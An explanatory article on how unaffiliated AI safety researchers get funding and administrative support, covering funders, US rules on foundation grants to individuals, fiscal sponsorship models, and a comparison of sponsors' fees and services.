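# Administrative Support for Independent AI Safety Researchers

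## What an employer provides that a grant does not

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It includes technical work on AI systems and work on the rules under which companies and governments build and use them. Many of the people who do this research have jobs at AI companies, universities, state institutes or non-profit groups. Independent (or unaffiliated) researchers rely on grants or savings, without an employer or university supporting their work. Administrative support gives them, piecemeal, the services an employer normally provides. A fiscal sponsor, for instance, is a charity that receives money for a project without charitable status and takes legal responsibility for how the money is used. Other organisations run payroll, arrange insurance, apply for visas, supply computing or lend an institutional title.

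In *Some advice on independent research*, Hobbhahn (2022) noted that people who can construct a good research agenda will often get job offers from existing institutions, while those who cannot will probably do poor research alone. That leaves independent work to people between jobs or degrees, people whose topic no organisation has taken up, people who want part-time work or a particular town, and people who would take a job if the field had enough of them. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who has lived on grants, commented under the post that he had not wanted to move to another city and that few organisations at the time would hire anyone remotely. How much support is worth to researchers depends on why they are independent. Six months without disability insurance may be a tolerable gamble for a 24-year-old on the way to a job, but it is a much worse one for a parent in the fifth year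 of grant renewals.

### Where the money comes from

For years the usual funder of a lone safety researcher was the Long-Term Future Fund. It was part of EA Funds, which pools donations from effective altruists, people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. From 2017 onwards the fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million by EA Funds' count, an average of a little over $40,000 each. It closed in August 2026. Caleb Parikh, who led it, gave several reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), including that the managers had other valuable things to do. Another reason was that many of the fund's legally complex grants had taken disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for the charity that housed it. This matters to unaffiliated researchers because Parikh counted grants to individuals as legally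 complex.

Individuals can still apply to its successor. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, the new fund's grants are typically $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000. The fund started with about $1 million, enough to pay ten people $100,000 each.

More money is available through Lightcone Commons, a platform where several donors consider the same applications and split the cost of those they like. Oliver Habryka, who launched it, wrote in *Lightcone Commons* (2026) that he expected the first round in 2026 to pay out $15 million to $25 million. Individuals anywhere may apply, although Lightcone Commons warns in *Apply for funding* that sending money to Russia or India is close to impossible. The Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* is also open to individuals. It awards a total of $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, typically in grants of $10,000 to over $300,000.

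Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, also pays individuals, but mostly for purposes other than direct research. *Career development and transition funding* supports people in any country who want to study, change careers or explore a field; one of its examples is a recent physics PhD who spends six months on a self-guided machine learning course. A separate programme funds individuals who want to build up the field, for example through mentoring or events, and *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* makes clear that direct research is not the programme's main purpose. Neither programme is well suited to a researcher who is past the training stage and wants to do another year of research.

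Other funders pay only organisations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the investor Jaan Tallinn, cannot recommend a grant to an individual without a fiscal sponsor, and it requires an agreement with the sponsor before the researcher applies. In September, Humanity AI (2026) opened a $10 million call to US non-profits only, for community-led AI projects rather than safety research. Some funders' grants are, in practice, too large for one person's salary. The AI Safety Fund, managed by an industry body of AI companies, gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees in December 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The grants averaged over $450,000, and recipients included the California Institute of Technology and the evaluation group Apollo Research.

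Part of this variety comes from US charity law, which sorts the bodies that hold philanthropic money. A public charity is a tax-exempt organisation under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code that, according to the IRS, usually draws support from many sources, such as the general public, government agencies and other charities. Most funders can give to one without special procedures. A private foundation is also a 501(c)(3) organisation, but its money typically comes from one family or company, and a family or small group controls it. It faces stricter rules when it gives to individuals or to bodies that are not charities. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor gives up legal control of the money but keeps what the IRS calls "advisory privileges" over where it goes. The charity owes a 20% excise tax on any distribution from the account that the law treats as taxable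 (EY, 2023), so it has good reason to be careful about whom it pays.

An applicant may never learn which donor funded a given grant. Habryka wrote that each donor on Lightcone Commons can restrict the kinds of recipient it will pay, on ethical, legal or tax grounds. Some can make only charitable grants. Two applicants whom the evaluators like equally may therefore be able to get different amounts of money, because one is a charity and the other is a person.

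### What comes with a job

A researcher who joins a university department signs a contract, spends an afternoon on forms and then mostly stops thinking about the rest.

The university is a legal body that can receive money. When a funder awards a grant, the university signs the agreement, holds the funds, pays invoices from them and accounts to the funder for the spending. It also runs a payroll. Each pay period it calculates the researcher's wages, withholds income tax and social contributions, and sends these to the tax office along with the employer's own share.

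In the United States, an employer also commonly provides health insurance, often with disability insurance and a retirement plan, and the employer's own insurance covers lawsuits over the work. A foreign researcher needs the right to work in the country, and a university can apply to the immigration authority on that person's behalf. The university also has computing accounts, which matter because the field's experiments run on rented processors and on commercial AI models that charge by use. Finally, it gives the researcher an affiliation to list on papers and a university email address, from which strangers can tell roughly who is writing.

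An employer also provides colleagues and supervisors. Much of Hobbhahn's worry about independent research was that a lone researcher has neither, so nobody urges them to drop a failing project or sets them a deadline. Payroll firms and fiscal sponsors do not do this, so a researcher whose paperwork is flawless can still waste a year.

A grant to an individual usually brings money and an agreement about what it is for. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a grant programme open to individuals. Its *Apply for an ACX Grant 2025* (2025) answers a question about tax with "Consult your accountant", and adds the blog's opinion that a grant is ordinary taxable income in the US. A few funders offer more. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a call that closed in October 2026, let applicants ask for money, office space and computing together, and gave priority to people who would work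 in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin.

### Working it out alone

John Wentworth, who studies AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue what people intend) and the theory of agency, wrote the best-known guide to working independently in the field, *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). In it, Wentworth reported being 29, making about $90,000 that year and working on a self-chosen research agenda. Grant applications took a day each, and decisions came back in about a month. Wentworth had quit a job as a data scientist in late 2018 and tried several things before receiving a first grant in late 2019.

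Wentworth wrote that independence "means self-employment, and everything that goes with it". The guide then gives good advice about research: how to find an important problem, what to read, how to explain a strategy so that a grantmaker can follow it, and how long to allow before applying. It does not cover tax, insurance or contracts, so a reader could follow it, win a grant and not know what to do with the money. Wentworth was also writing as someone for whom the arrangement worked and who kept getting funded. The Long-Term Future Fund's grant report for *December 2021* (2021) lists $50,000 to Wentworth as a six-month salary for "general research".

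*Grantees* (Wagner, 2022), an August 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a friend's suggestion that Wagner apply for a grant and become a full-time researcher and writer. Wagner found the idea tempting and "somewhat insane", and asked how grants are taxed, how people arrange health care, disability insurance and retirement, and whether someone in mid-career with a family to house could live this way. Wagner had searched the forum and found plenty of career advice and lists of funders, but "surprisingly few answers" to these questions.

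A dozen people replied, describing private arrangements. Byrnes bought disability insurance, a health plan and retirement accounts separately and out of pocket. Byrnes also vaguely remembered that some organisation would take a researcher under its umbrella, but could not recall which, and later added a guess. Gavin Taylor, a grantee in Brazil, had hired a tax lawyer, whose advice surprised Taylor's accountant. The tax answers differed by country, and Linda Linsefors, who could explain the Swedish rule, asked further down the page how to file in Britain. Another commenter had no idea how people managed and wanted to know.

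Markus Amalthea Magnuson did not think the problem was special, answering that a grantee is essentially a freelancer and that freelancers have plenty of guides to read. The comparison largely holds for tax and insurance. It is less helpful for a grantee's other needs, because a freelancer sells services to a client and seldom needs a charity to receive the fee or an institution's name to be taken seriously by reviewers. A commenter named River saw an advantage in buying one's own benefits, since a grantee without dependants can skip life insurance and spend the money on something else. River also guessed that a $50,000 salary costs an employer $75,000 to $100,000 once taxes and benefits are included, and thought a fair comparison should use the full cost. The figures are rough, but an employee surely does cost more than the salary.

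Commenters disagreed most sharply about security. Byrnes reasoned that a researcher who wins a grant one year has good odds of winning another the next, with an extra year of experience and better connections. His own grants had always been renewed well before they ran out, though he acknowledged that this was a sample of one. Linch, another commenter, thought this too hopeful for beginners, because funders sometimes back a person with only a 20% chance of being outstanding to find out whether they are, so a first grant of three months or a year predicts little about a second. MHR added that American employees who lose their jobs can draw unemployment insurance and contractors ordinarily cannot. Byrnes had made exceptions for a grantee who wastes the money and gets a bad reputation, and for a general fall in funding, but he judged such a fall unlikely in the near future. Three months later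 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, and the Future Fund, one of the funders Wagner had asked about, collapsed with it.

The dozen volunteers on the forum were active members of the community that supplied much of the money, yet they were comparing notes with no shared guidance to start from. A dozen volunteers on one forum are not a representative sample, and people who had given up on grants were unlikely to be reading.

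### One year, $100,000, no employer

This section's example is a researcher who has just won a $100,000 grant for one year of work on AI safety. That is an ordinary sum, which matches the yearly rate of Wentworth's grant and falls within the Transformative AI Fund's usual range. The researcher works alone at home and lives in the United States, except where a question concerns living elsewhere. The researcher plans to run experiments on AI models and publish a paper. The $100,000 is the whole award, not a salary, so rent, tax, insurance, computing and any fee for handling the money must all come out of it. It works out to $8,333 a month.

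With no employer to settle them, six questions fall to the researcher:

1. Who can receive the $100,000: the researcher in person, or a charity that holds it for the project?
2. Does the money count as wages, as a fee for services or as something else, and who works out the tax and pays it?
3. Who bears the cost if the researcher falls ill, can no longer work or gets sued?
4. If the researcher is not a citizen of the country where the work takes place, what gives the right to do it there, and who can apply for that right?
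5. Who holds the accounts for processors and AI models, and how much of the grant do they use up?
6. Which institution, if any, stands under the researcher's name on the paper, and do readers and reviewers care?

An independent researcher does not need all of these things at once. An affiliation to list on a paper is not needed until there is a paper. A researcher may need a sponsor, however, before receiving any grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires applicants to have a sponsor's agreement at the start of a process that generally takes six to eight months and may not result in a grant.

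## How fiscal sponsorship works in law

US law lets a person accept $100,000 to do a year of research. The legal obstacles usually fall on the funder. Some funders would owe a tax if they paid the researcher directly. Others could avoid the tax, but only by doing paperwork that a grant to a charity would not require.

### Why a funder may not pay a person

Section 4945 of the US tax code imposes an excise tax, currently 20%, on a private foundation's "taxable expenditures". By default, these include grants to individuals for "travel, study, or other similar purposes". A foundation that sent $100,000 directly to a researcher could owe $20,000 in tax.

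Section 4945(g) provides an exception. According to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants*, the foundation must choose grantees on an objective and non-discriminatory basis, follow a procedure that the IRS approved in advance, and give the money for one of a few purposes. One of these is to "achieve a specific objective, produce a report or other similar product", which reasonably fits a year of experiments and a paper.

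A foundation needs approval only once, because under the Treasury Department's *§ 53.4945-4 Grants to individuals*, the IRS reviews its system for making grants to individuals rather than each grant. If the IRS has not objected by the 45th day after a proper request, the foundation may treat the system as approved. The foundation also doesn't have to hold a competition if one person is exceptionally qualified for the work. Some foundations do seek this approval to fund research. In the IRS's *Determination Letter 201952010* (2019), one received approval to fund individual scientists.

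The IRS can still refuse approval after the 45 days. In a 1981 ruling on such a case, the IRS let the foundation finish paying the fixed grants it had already awarded but held that any renewals were taxable. A researcher who already had a grant when the IRS refused would get the rest of the year's money but probably wouldn't be renewed for a second year.

After the award, the foundation must collect a report at least once a year and a final account of how the money was spent, and keep records on every grantee. If it suspects misuse, it must investigate and withhold further payments as far as it can. A foundation that otherwise gives only to charities may decide that funding one researcher isn't worth this extra work.

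Every payment from a donor-advised fund to an individual is taxable, so the charity that runs the account will normally refuse to make one. But a public charity spending its own money can pay individuals, as the Long-Term Future Fund did for years, if it documents that the payments served its charitable purposes.

A researcher cannot avoid this by forming a company. When a private foundation pays an organisation that is not a public charity, section 4945(h) generally requires "expenditure responsibility", whose steps the IRS lists in *IRC Section 4945(h)*. Before paying, the foundation must look into the history and experience of the organisation and its managers. It must also get a signed promise that the organisation will repay anything it does not spend on the grant's purpose, report every year, let the foundation inspect its books, and not use the money for lobbying or elections. The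 foundation must then report the grant to the IRS in detail. When one foundation left such a grant off its annual return and added it in an amended return after the deadline, the IRS held that the grant was still taxable.

A foundation that makes a grant to an ordinary public charity does not have to exercise expenditure responsibility or get the approval required for grants to individuals, as long as the charity is the real recipient.

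### Control and discretion

The term "fiscal sponsorship" appears nowhere in the tax code or the Treasury's regulations, as the House Ways and Means Committee noted in *H.R. 9721, Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). The practice rests largely on revenue rulings, which are official statements of how the IRS applies the law to a set of facts. The central one, the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 68-489* (1968), is less than a page long. It concerned a charity that had given some of its money to organisations that were not charities. The IRS let the charity keep its tax exemption because it had paid only for specific projects that served its own charitable purposes, kept control and discretion over the use of the money, and kept records showing where the money went.

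Discretion is the demanding part. A sponsor that would pay the researcher whatever happened has none, however good its records are.

If A gives money to charity B on terms that oblige B to pass it to C, the law treats A as having given to C, and B is a "conduit". *Rev. Rul. 63-252* (1963) sets out the IRS's reasoning, which it applied to Americans who wanted to deduct gifts that ended up with foreign charities. Whether they could do so depended on who had decided to send the money abroad. Donors could not deduct gifts to a US charity whose charter committed it to send its receipts to a foreign organisation, because that charity was the recipient in name only. They could deduct their gifts if the US charity reviewed and approved foreign projects for itself and paid for them from its general funds.

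A 1961 IRS ruling, which Church Law & Tax summarises in *IRS Letter Ruling 200250029*, is closer to the researcher's position. A donor gave money to a university and required it to fund a particular professor's project. The university had no discretion over the money, so the IRS called it a conduit and treated the professor as the real recipient of the gift.

*Conduit Organizations*, a training text for IRS staff by Huetter and Brockner, reduces the court cases to a test of whether the charity has full control of the money, and discretion over its use, so that it can make sure the money serves the charity's purposes. The answer depends on whether the donor earmarked the gift for one person, whether there was an understanding, written or not, that only that person would benefit, and whom the donor meant to help.

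In one case, parents paid a foundation their children's school fees plus 15%, and the foundation paid the schools. The Tax Court allowed no deduction. In another, a missionary society invited donors to support particular missionaries, but it pooled the gifts and paid each missionary according to need, sometimes more or less than donors had sent for that missionary. Those gifts were deductible. A fiscal sponsor that takes its percentage and forwards the rest without question looks uncomfortably like the foundation in the first case.

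A sponsor must exercise the control over grants that it promises on paper. In 2011 the IRS refused tax exemption to an organisation that had said it would vet every grantee and monitor the money, according to the law firm Adler & Colvin. Its board never met, outsiders could sign its cheques, and it kept no records of monitoring. In *Determination Letter 201751015* (2017), the IRS revoked a charity's exemption, partly because the charity forwarded donations abroad with no proposals to judge and no proof of control, and partly because an insider had cashed cheques made out to cash.

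### Following the money

Lawyers refer to the lawful arrangements by letters from *Fiscal Sponsorship: 6 Ways To Do It Right*, a book first published in 1993. Models A and C are the common ones.

In comprehensive sponsorship, or Model A, the researcher brings the project to a sponsor, which decides whether the work serves the sponsor's purposes. If it does, the two sign an agreement and the project becomes an internal programme of the sponsor, with no legal existence of its own. The sponsor then applies for the $100,000, often with the researcher writing the application as its agent. The grant agreement names the sponsor as grantee and restricts the money to the project. The sponsor takes a percentage as a fee for its general budget and keeps the rest in a restricted fund, from which it pays the researcher's wages and computing bill.

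The researcher usually continues to run the work. Sponsors typically leave daily management to a project director or an advisory committee, who act as the sponsor's agents, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Highlights from the 2026 ABA Fall Tax Meeting* (2026). The sponsor keeps the final say. *Fiscal Sponsorships*, a guide from Northeastern University School of Law, gives the hypothetical example of a community garden that has become a foundation's programme. If the foundation dislikes the garden's direction, the foundation's board can change it as it sees fit.

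In grant-based sponsorship, or Model C, the researcher applies to the sponsor, the sponsor approves the researcher as a suitable grantee, and they sign a grant agreement before any fundraising starts (Nonprofit Law Blog, *A Deeper Examination Model C Fiscal Sponsorship*). The funder then pays the sponsor, which makes its own grant to the researcher. The sponsor may pay in instalments or reimburse expenses, and it collects reports on how the researcher spent the money. It can refuse to pay if it has good reason to think the money will go to something non-charitable. The sponsor usually can't make a general grant "to support your work", because the researcher, unlike the sponsor, has no legal duty to stick to charitable purposes.

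| | Comprehensive (Model A) | Grant-based (Model C) |
|---|---|---|
| Funder's grantee | The sponsor | The sponsor |
| Researcher's position | Usually the sponsor's employee | The sponsor's grantee |
| Owner of the money | The sponsor, until it pays wages and bills | The sponsor until it makes its grant, then the researcher, on the grant's terms |
| Owner of equipment, code and papers | The sponsor, unless the agreement provides otherwise | The researcher, unless the agreement provides otherwise |
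| Liability for the work | The sponsor | Mainly the researcher |

The sponsor is the grantee in both columns, and funders often get this wrong. Nonprofit Law Blog's *How to Make Grants to Fiscally Sponsored Projects* describes badly drafted agreements from some "very big, well-known funders" that name the project as the grantee. Under Model C, a foundation should restrict its grant only to the project's purpose. Requiring the sponsor to pass the money to the researcher makes the sponsor a conduit. The researcher can cause the same problem by asking donors for money as if the gift were to the researcher. The request has to come from someone acting for the sponsor.

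Under Model A, the researcher gets an employer along with the grant, while under Model C the researcher gets only the grant and must arrange tax, insurance and legal cover alone. Model C appeals to sponsors partly because it can limit their liability for what the project does. Erin Bradrick, a lawyer at the firm behind Nonprofit Law Blog, wants to reserve the term "fiscal sponsorship" for Model A, and a colleague there agrees, because the shared name has confused funders and legislators. A researcher choosing between offers may therefore want to ask which model a sponsor uses before asking what it charges.

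A third arrangement, Model B, can suit someone who works alone. The sponsor hires the researcher as an independent contractor to produce a result. Colvin's *Fiscal Sponsorship Models and How They Evolved* gives a single consultant or a sculptor as typical cases. The research is still the sponsor's programme, but the contractor pays the project's expenses and keeps separate accounts. *6 Ways* also has a Model L, in which the sponsor owns a limited liability company that houses the project, though this is a lot of structure for a project with one salary. According to *The Models*, a summary drawn from the book, the company can receive grants in its own name and shields the sponsor from the project's liabilities.

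### Services that resemble sponsorship

Until the 1990s, people commonly called the sponsor a "fiscal agent", and some still do. Colvin and Petit explain in *Synopsis* that the older arrangements could be criticized as mere conduits, and that "fiscal sponsor" has since become the more appropriate label. If the charity is the researcher's agent, it holds the researcher's money and must follow the researcher's instructions, so it has no discretion and a gift to it is a gift to the researcher. A contract that calls the charity a sponsor but gives the researcher the right to direct every payment has the same defect.

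H.R. 9721, a bill before Congress, seems to blur this distinction. One of its two definitions of sponsorship covers a charity that agrees, for payment, to receive and administer funds "on behalf of the other person". Nonprofit Law Blog's *HR 9721* (2026) objects that this describes a fiscal agent, because a proper sponsor receives money on its own behalf. The bill would make charities report each sponsorship arrangement to the IRS, including the sums involved and the name of the person who manages it for the sponsor. According to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of H.R. 9721, the "Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act of 2026"* (2026), it would also tax a charity 20% of anything it transferred as an improper conduit, and 100% if it failed to correct the transfer.

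The Ways and Means Committee approved the bill by 23 votes to 15 in July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Lloyd Smucker's *Smucker Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act Advances Through Ways and Means Committee* (2026). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Separately, a Treasury lawyer told a conference in May that the IRS would define fiscal sponsorship for the first time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nonprofits Fear Drop in Charity Work After New Trump Policy*.

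An employer of record is a worker's legal employer in a given country. It runs the payroll and handles the local employment paperwork, while its client directs the work and supplies the money. It has no charitable purpose for a grant to serve, so hiring one does not enable a foundation to pay a grant. A sponsor might well use one, though, to employ a researcher in a country where the sponsor has no office.

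An existing charity can hire a bookkeeper or an administrative firm to pay its bills and prepare its accounts, an arrangement that lawyers call Model F. In *What Is Fiscal Sponsorship*, Petit distinguishes Model F from the other models by who is "in the driver's seat". Under Models A and C it is the sponsor, and under Model F it is the charity that hired the help. An unaffiliated researcher can also buy this help but would still have no charity to receive the grant.

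### Founding a charity instead

The researcher could set up a charity and become its only employee. This requires incorporating in a state, appointing a board of directors and applying to the IRS for 501(c)(3) status. The short application, Form 1023-EZ, is only for organisations that expect to take in no more than $50,000 in each of the next three years and own no more than $250,000, so a single $100,000 grant rules it out. The full application asks for a detailed account of planned activities and finances, and approval usually takes months. Colvin reports a personal record of 11 days, for a foundation to find a kidnapped 12-year-old. The charity must also file a return each year, although one that takes in less than $200,000 and owns less than $500,000 can generally use a shorter version.

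A 501(c)(3) organisation counts as a private foundation unless it can show otherwise, usually by passing a public-support test. At least a third of its support over five years must come from the public, and money from any one private donor counts toward that third only up to 2% of total support.

Suppose one wealthy donor gives the researcher's charity $100,000 a year for five years. Only $10,000 of the charity's $500,000 in total support counts as public, and it needs about $166,667 to pass the test. The $10,000 is also far below the 10% minimum, or $50,000, for a more lenient version of the test. If the same $500,000 had come from a broadly supported public charity, and no donor had earmarked it, all of it would have counted.

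The IRS does not apply the public support test during a new charity's first five years, so a one-year project might never face it. But the applicant must show at the outset that the charity can reasonably expect to pass, which is difficult with one donor and no plan to find more. If the charity is classified as a private foundation, other foundations must exercise expenditure responsibility when they pay it, which brings back the paperwork the charity was meant to avoid. Setting up a charity makes more sense for a group that expects to last and to raise money from many donors.

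### When the sponsor's control matters

Suppose a funder wants to support only this researcher and wants a guarantee that the $100,000 will reach them. The Treasury's regulation on grants to individuals gives several examples of this kind. In one, a foundation gives a university $100,000 for a biochemistry project that several people could run, suggests a scientist, and wants the money back if the university cannot hire that scientist. For tax purposes, the foundation has paid the scientist, because it chose who would run the project. If the university chooses the scientist before asking for the money, the foundation has paid the university, even if the university must return the money should the scientist decline.

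Another of the regulation's examples looks more like an independent researcher's situation. A professor finds a foundation interested in a project. The university examines the proposal, formally adopts it and submits it as its own. The foundation's money counts as a grant to the university, even if the foundation keeps a right to renegotiate if the professor stops doing the work. A researcher can follow the same order by having the sponsor review and adopt the project before the application goes in.

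The comparison is imperfect because the professor already worked at the university, which had other duties to weigh against the project. A sponsor that earns a fee on each project has less reason to refuse, so it needs some record of its own assessment of the researcher's qualifications. The example also depends on the charity supervising the work, which fits Model A better than Model C. A sponsor cannot lawfully give a funder a guarantee. A foundation that insists on one would have to use its own approved procedure for individuals instead, and an ordinary donor who insists on one would have to give up the deduction.

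Now suppose the researcher takes a job at an AI company after six months, with $50,000 unspent. Under Model A, the money belongs to the sponsor and stays restricted to the project. The sponsor can hire someone else to finish the work, if the grant agreement allows it, or agree with the funder on what to do with the money. It cannot simply give the balance to the researcher. Exit rights in the original agreement help a researcher who wants to continue the project elsewhere, because they let it move to another charity. Without them, a departure can end in court, as it did when the Save the Manatee Club tried to leave the Florida Audubon Society in 1992. Under Model C, the sponsor keeps whatever it has not yet paid out, and the researcher normally has to return any grant money not spent on the project.

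Under US copyright law, code and draft papers that an employee writes on the job generally belong to the employer. Researchers under Model A who want to take their code with them when they leave should settle its ownership in the agreement before they start writing the code.

In the last case, the experiments reveal a danger that existing tests miss, and the researcher urges senators to vote for a bill that would require better tests, which counts as lobbying. A public charity may lobby as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of its activities, but it may not take part in election campaigns. Many charities choose a numerical limit instead of the vague "substantial part" standard. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its purposes, with lower percentages above that and a cap of $1 million. Under this limit, a sponsor that spends $10 million a year may spend up to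 $650,000 on lobbying.

Under Model A, the researcher's lobbying counts as the sponsor's, and all the sponsor's projects share one lobbying allowance. The sponsor may tell the researcher to stop because another project has used up the allowance. Under Model C, the sponsor can forbid lobbying with its grant, but the researcher can still lobby with other money. If the money originally comes from a private foundation, the foundation owes tax on any grant it earmarks for lobbying.

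Much of what safety researchers do for policymakers falls outside these limits. Advising an agency on a regulation is not lobbying in this sense, because a regulation is not legislation. A paper can favour a bill without counting as lobbying if it sets out the evidence fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own view and does not directly urge them to contact legislators.

### Britain and Germany

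In England and Wales, a charity's trustees may fund a person or an ordinary company if the payment furthers the charity's purposes, and they must take reasonable care that the money goes to those purposes. The law does not divide charities into public charities and private foundations, has no public-support test, and does not require a charity to have its procedures approved before it pays individuals. A British researcher may still want a sponsor because a funder pays only charities, but the funder has less legal reason to require one.

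Under German law, a tax-privileged body should in principle pursue its purposes directly. It can do so through a *Hilfsperson*, an auxiliary whose work counts as the charity's own if the charity can direct it. This arrangement resembles Model A. German charities can also pass money to other bodies under separate rules. A US private foundation that pays a British or German charity still generally has to exercise expenditure responsibility or establish that the charity is equivalent to a US public charity.

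## Who sponsors AI safety research, at what price, and how much time it saves

About ten charities offer fiscal sponsorship to AI safety projects. Those that publish a price mostly charge between 5% and 10% of a project's funding. This is normal for fiscal sponsors, which generally charge no more than 10% of donations, sometimes plus a set-up fee, according to *Fiscal Sponsorship* (2020), a toolkit from the New York public-interest law group NYLPI. Several of the charities are mainly for teams, so a researcher working alone has fewer choices.

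### Sponsors that take individuals

Ashgro best fits the researcher with a $100,000 grant. It sponsors only AI safety projects, and its *FAQs* give an independent technical researcher with a grant as an example of a strong candidate. It generally uses comprehensive sponsorship (Model A), which makes the researcher its employee. The fee is typically 5% to 10% of the project's revenue, depending on its size, complexity and number of employees. A lone researcher's project is small but simple, so it is hard to guess which end of the range would apply. Ashgro can work with projects in most countries.

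Convergence Analysis, a research charity that also hosts a few outside teams, charges about 7% of what a project spends. In *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, it promises a yes or no within two weeks of an introductory call and requires projects to spend at least $100,000 a year. At 7%, a $100,000 grant covers $93,458 of spending and a $6,542 fee, so the project would miss the minimum unless Convergence counts its fee as spending.

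Manifund is a charity that lets donors choose projects to fund or delegate a budget to grantmakers who choose for them. It pays researchers grants rather than employing them, so the arrangement is closer to Model C than to Model A. Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* mentions independent researchers among the people it can pay, and says that Manifund handles the sponsorship, grant agreement and bank transfer. Manifund takes 5% of donations. Its *Ways to give* defends this fee as a test of Manifund's usefulness, saying that Manifund should stop doing its work if the work adds less value for donors than it costs. By Manifund's count, its regranting programme has made 331 grants worth $5.1 million in total, or about $15,000 each, so a $100,000 grant would be unusually large. Manifund is probably more useful to someone still looking for money than to someone who has just won a grant elsewhere.

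AISafety.com's *Founder Toolkit* (2026), a directory for people who want to start safety organisations, lists two more sponsors that work with individual researchers. The AI Alignment Foundation, which the technology company AE Studio founded, offers grants and sponsorship to independent researchers, among others. It has a portfolio of research directions that it considers neglected, so a researcher's topic may matter more there than at Ashgro. Beacon, which was new in March 2026, offers "bureaucracy shielding" to researchers who work on catastrophic risks. The directory gives no fee for either sponsor, or for Players Philanthropy Fund, a general sponsor with more than 600 projects worldwide. The fund's staff might need more explanation of why a year of experiments on AI models is charitable.

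### Sponsors built for teams

Rethink Priorities, another research charity, offers the widest range of services, and its published fee, typically starting at 14%, is the highest. According to Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects*, a five-person team handles payroll and benefits, runs hiring rounds, helps staff apply for US and UK work visas and organises events. It can also hire people in many other countries through an employer of record. By the end of 2025 it had supported 15 projects that together had spent $19.7 million and taken on 114 staff. Those projects averaged $1.3 million and nearly eight people each, so a researcher working alone would probably use little of what the 14% pays for.

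Places are also scarce. Rethink Priorities had received 195 expressions of interest by the end of 2025. Impala's *Rethink Priorities* reproduces an earlier count, with figures for 2023, of 71 expressions of interest and 12 projects. If both counts are right, the next 124 expressions of interest led to three new projects. Expressing interest takes little effort and many of the proposals may have been unsuitable, but planning a year around getting in would still be risky.

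Anti Entropy, a charity that helps non-profits with their operations, runs a programme called SparkWell for projects that are meant to become independent organisations. SparkWell hosts them for 6, 12 or 24 months and charges 7% of what they raise or receive in that time. The price includes bookkeeping, a company card, mentoring and help with setting up a separate legal entity. The 12-month track is the right length for a one-year grant, but much of the programme would be of no use to a researcher who doesn't want to start an organisation.

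The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) has supported research on existential risk since 2017. It says it has supported more than 150 groups and projects and spent over $33 million on its programmes. Its traditional clients are university research groups, for which it buys equipment and software, pays for travel and hires outside experts when the university's administration would be slow or refuse. Donors cover the cost, so the groups and individual academics BERI selects get this help free. In 2017, for example, BERI asked the funder then called Open Philanthropy for $403,890 to pay its core team and hire staff for a collaboration with a single Berkeley research centre. BERI also offers conventional sponsorship but does not list a fee for it on its home page.

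| Sponsor | Model | Fee | Main services | Countries | Lone researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | Comprehensive (A) | 5–10% of revenue | Accounting, expenses, HR, legal and tax compliance | Most | Yes, with a grant in hand |
| Convergence Analysis | Holds the funds and pays the team | About 7% of spending | Payments, bookkeeping, tax filings | Has hosted a team in Oxford | If spending reaches $100,000 a year |
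| Manifund | Makes its own grants, closest to C | 5% of donations | Grant agreements and payments | Not specified | Yes |
| SparkWell | Temporary home before independence | 7% of funds raised or received | Bookkeeping, compliance, mentoring | Has hosted a Brazilian project | Aimed at future organisations |
| Rethink Priorities | Hires the project's staff | From 14% | Payroll, benefits, recruitment, visas, events | US, UK and many others | Possible, but projects average eight staff |
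| BERI | University collaborations and fiscal sponsorship | Free to selected academics | Purchasing, HR, grant administration | Worldwide | Academics yes, others case by case |

Most of these sponsors want a project to have funding, or a good prospect of it, before they take it on. Ashgro's example of a strong candidate already has a grant, and Convergence asks for "strong funding prospects". Anti Entropy accepted one applicant, a proposed grantmaking charity called the AI Safety Research Fund, on condition that it first raise some money. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund wants individuals to have a sponsor first, so a newcomer can get stuck with neither a sponsor nor a grant. A conditional agreement, in which the sponsor promises to host the project if the grant arrives, would probably solve this.

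### How much money goes through sponsors

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names the charity that is to receive each grant, so readers can count the grants that go through sponsors. It lists 88 entries and recommends $34.33 million in all. Ashgro is the named recipient in eight entries, one shared with another charity. BERI and Players Philanthropy Fund are named in three each, and Convergence in one. Rethink Priorities is named in two for outside projects, as is the Hack Foundation, which sponsors projects of many kinds. These 19 entries total about $6.1 million.

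In at least 13 more entries, the money was to go to a charity with a different name from the project's, often a research group hosting the project. More than a third of the entries therefore relied on another organisation's legal status. The total is approximate because some of the money depended on matching donations and the fund warned that details such as sponsors could change.

Few of the projects belong to one person. Ashgro's entries range from $74,000 for Catalyze Impact, which helps people start safety organisations, to $564,000 for a project called Medronho. The $100,000 researcher would be among Ashgro's smaller clients but within that range. Convergence's only entry is $66,000 for a project called Modeling Cooperation. That is below Convergence's $100,000 minimum, so either the project had other income or the minimum is flexible.

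Three entries name an individual. John Wentworth, who wrote the guide to independent research while living on grants, was listed to receive $258,000 through Lightcone Infrastructure, the charity that runs the online forum LessWrong. David Lorell was listed to receive $230,000 through the same charity, and James Payor $202,000 through the Good Forever Foundation. *Founder Toolkit* lists neither charity as a fiscal sponsor. Established researchers seem able to find hosts that don't advertise for clients, presumably through people they know. Researchers without those connections have to rely on the public list.

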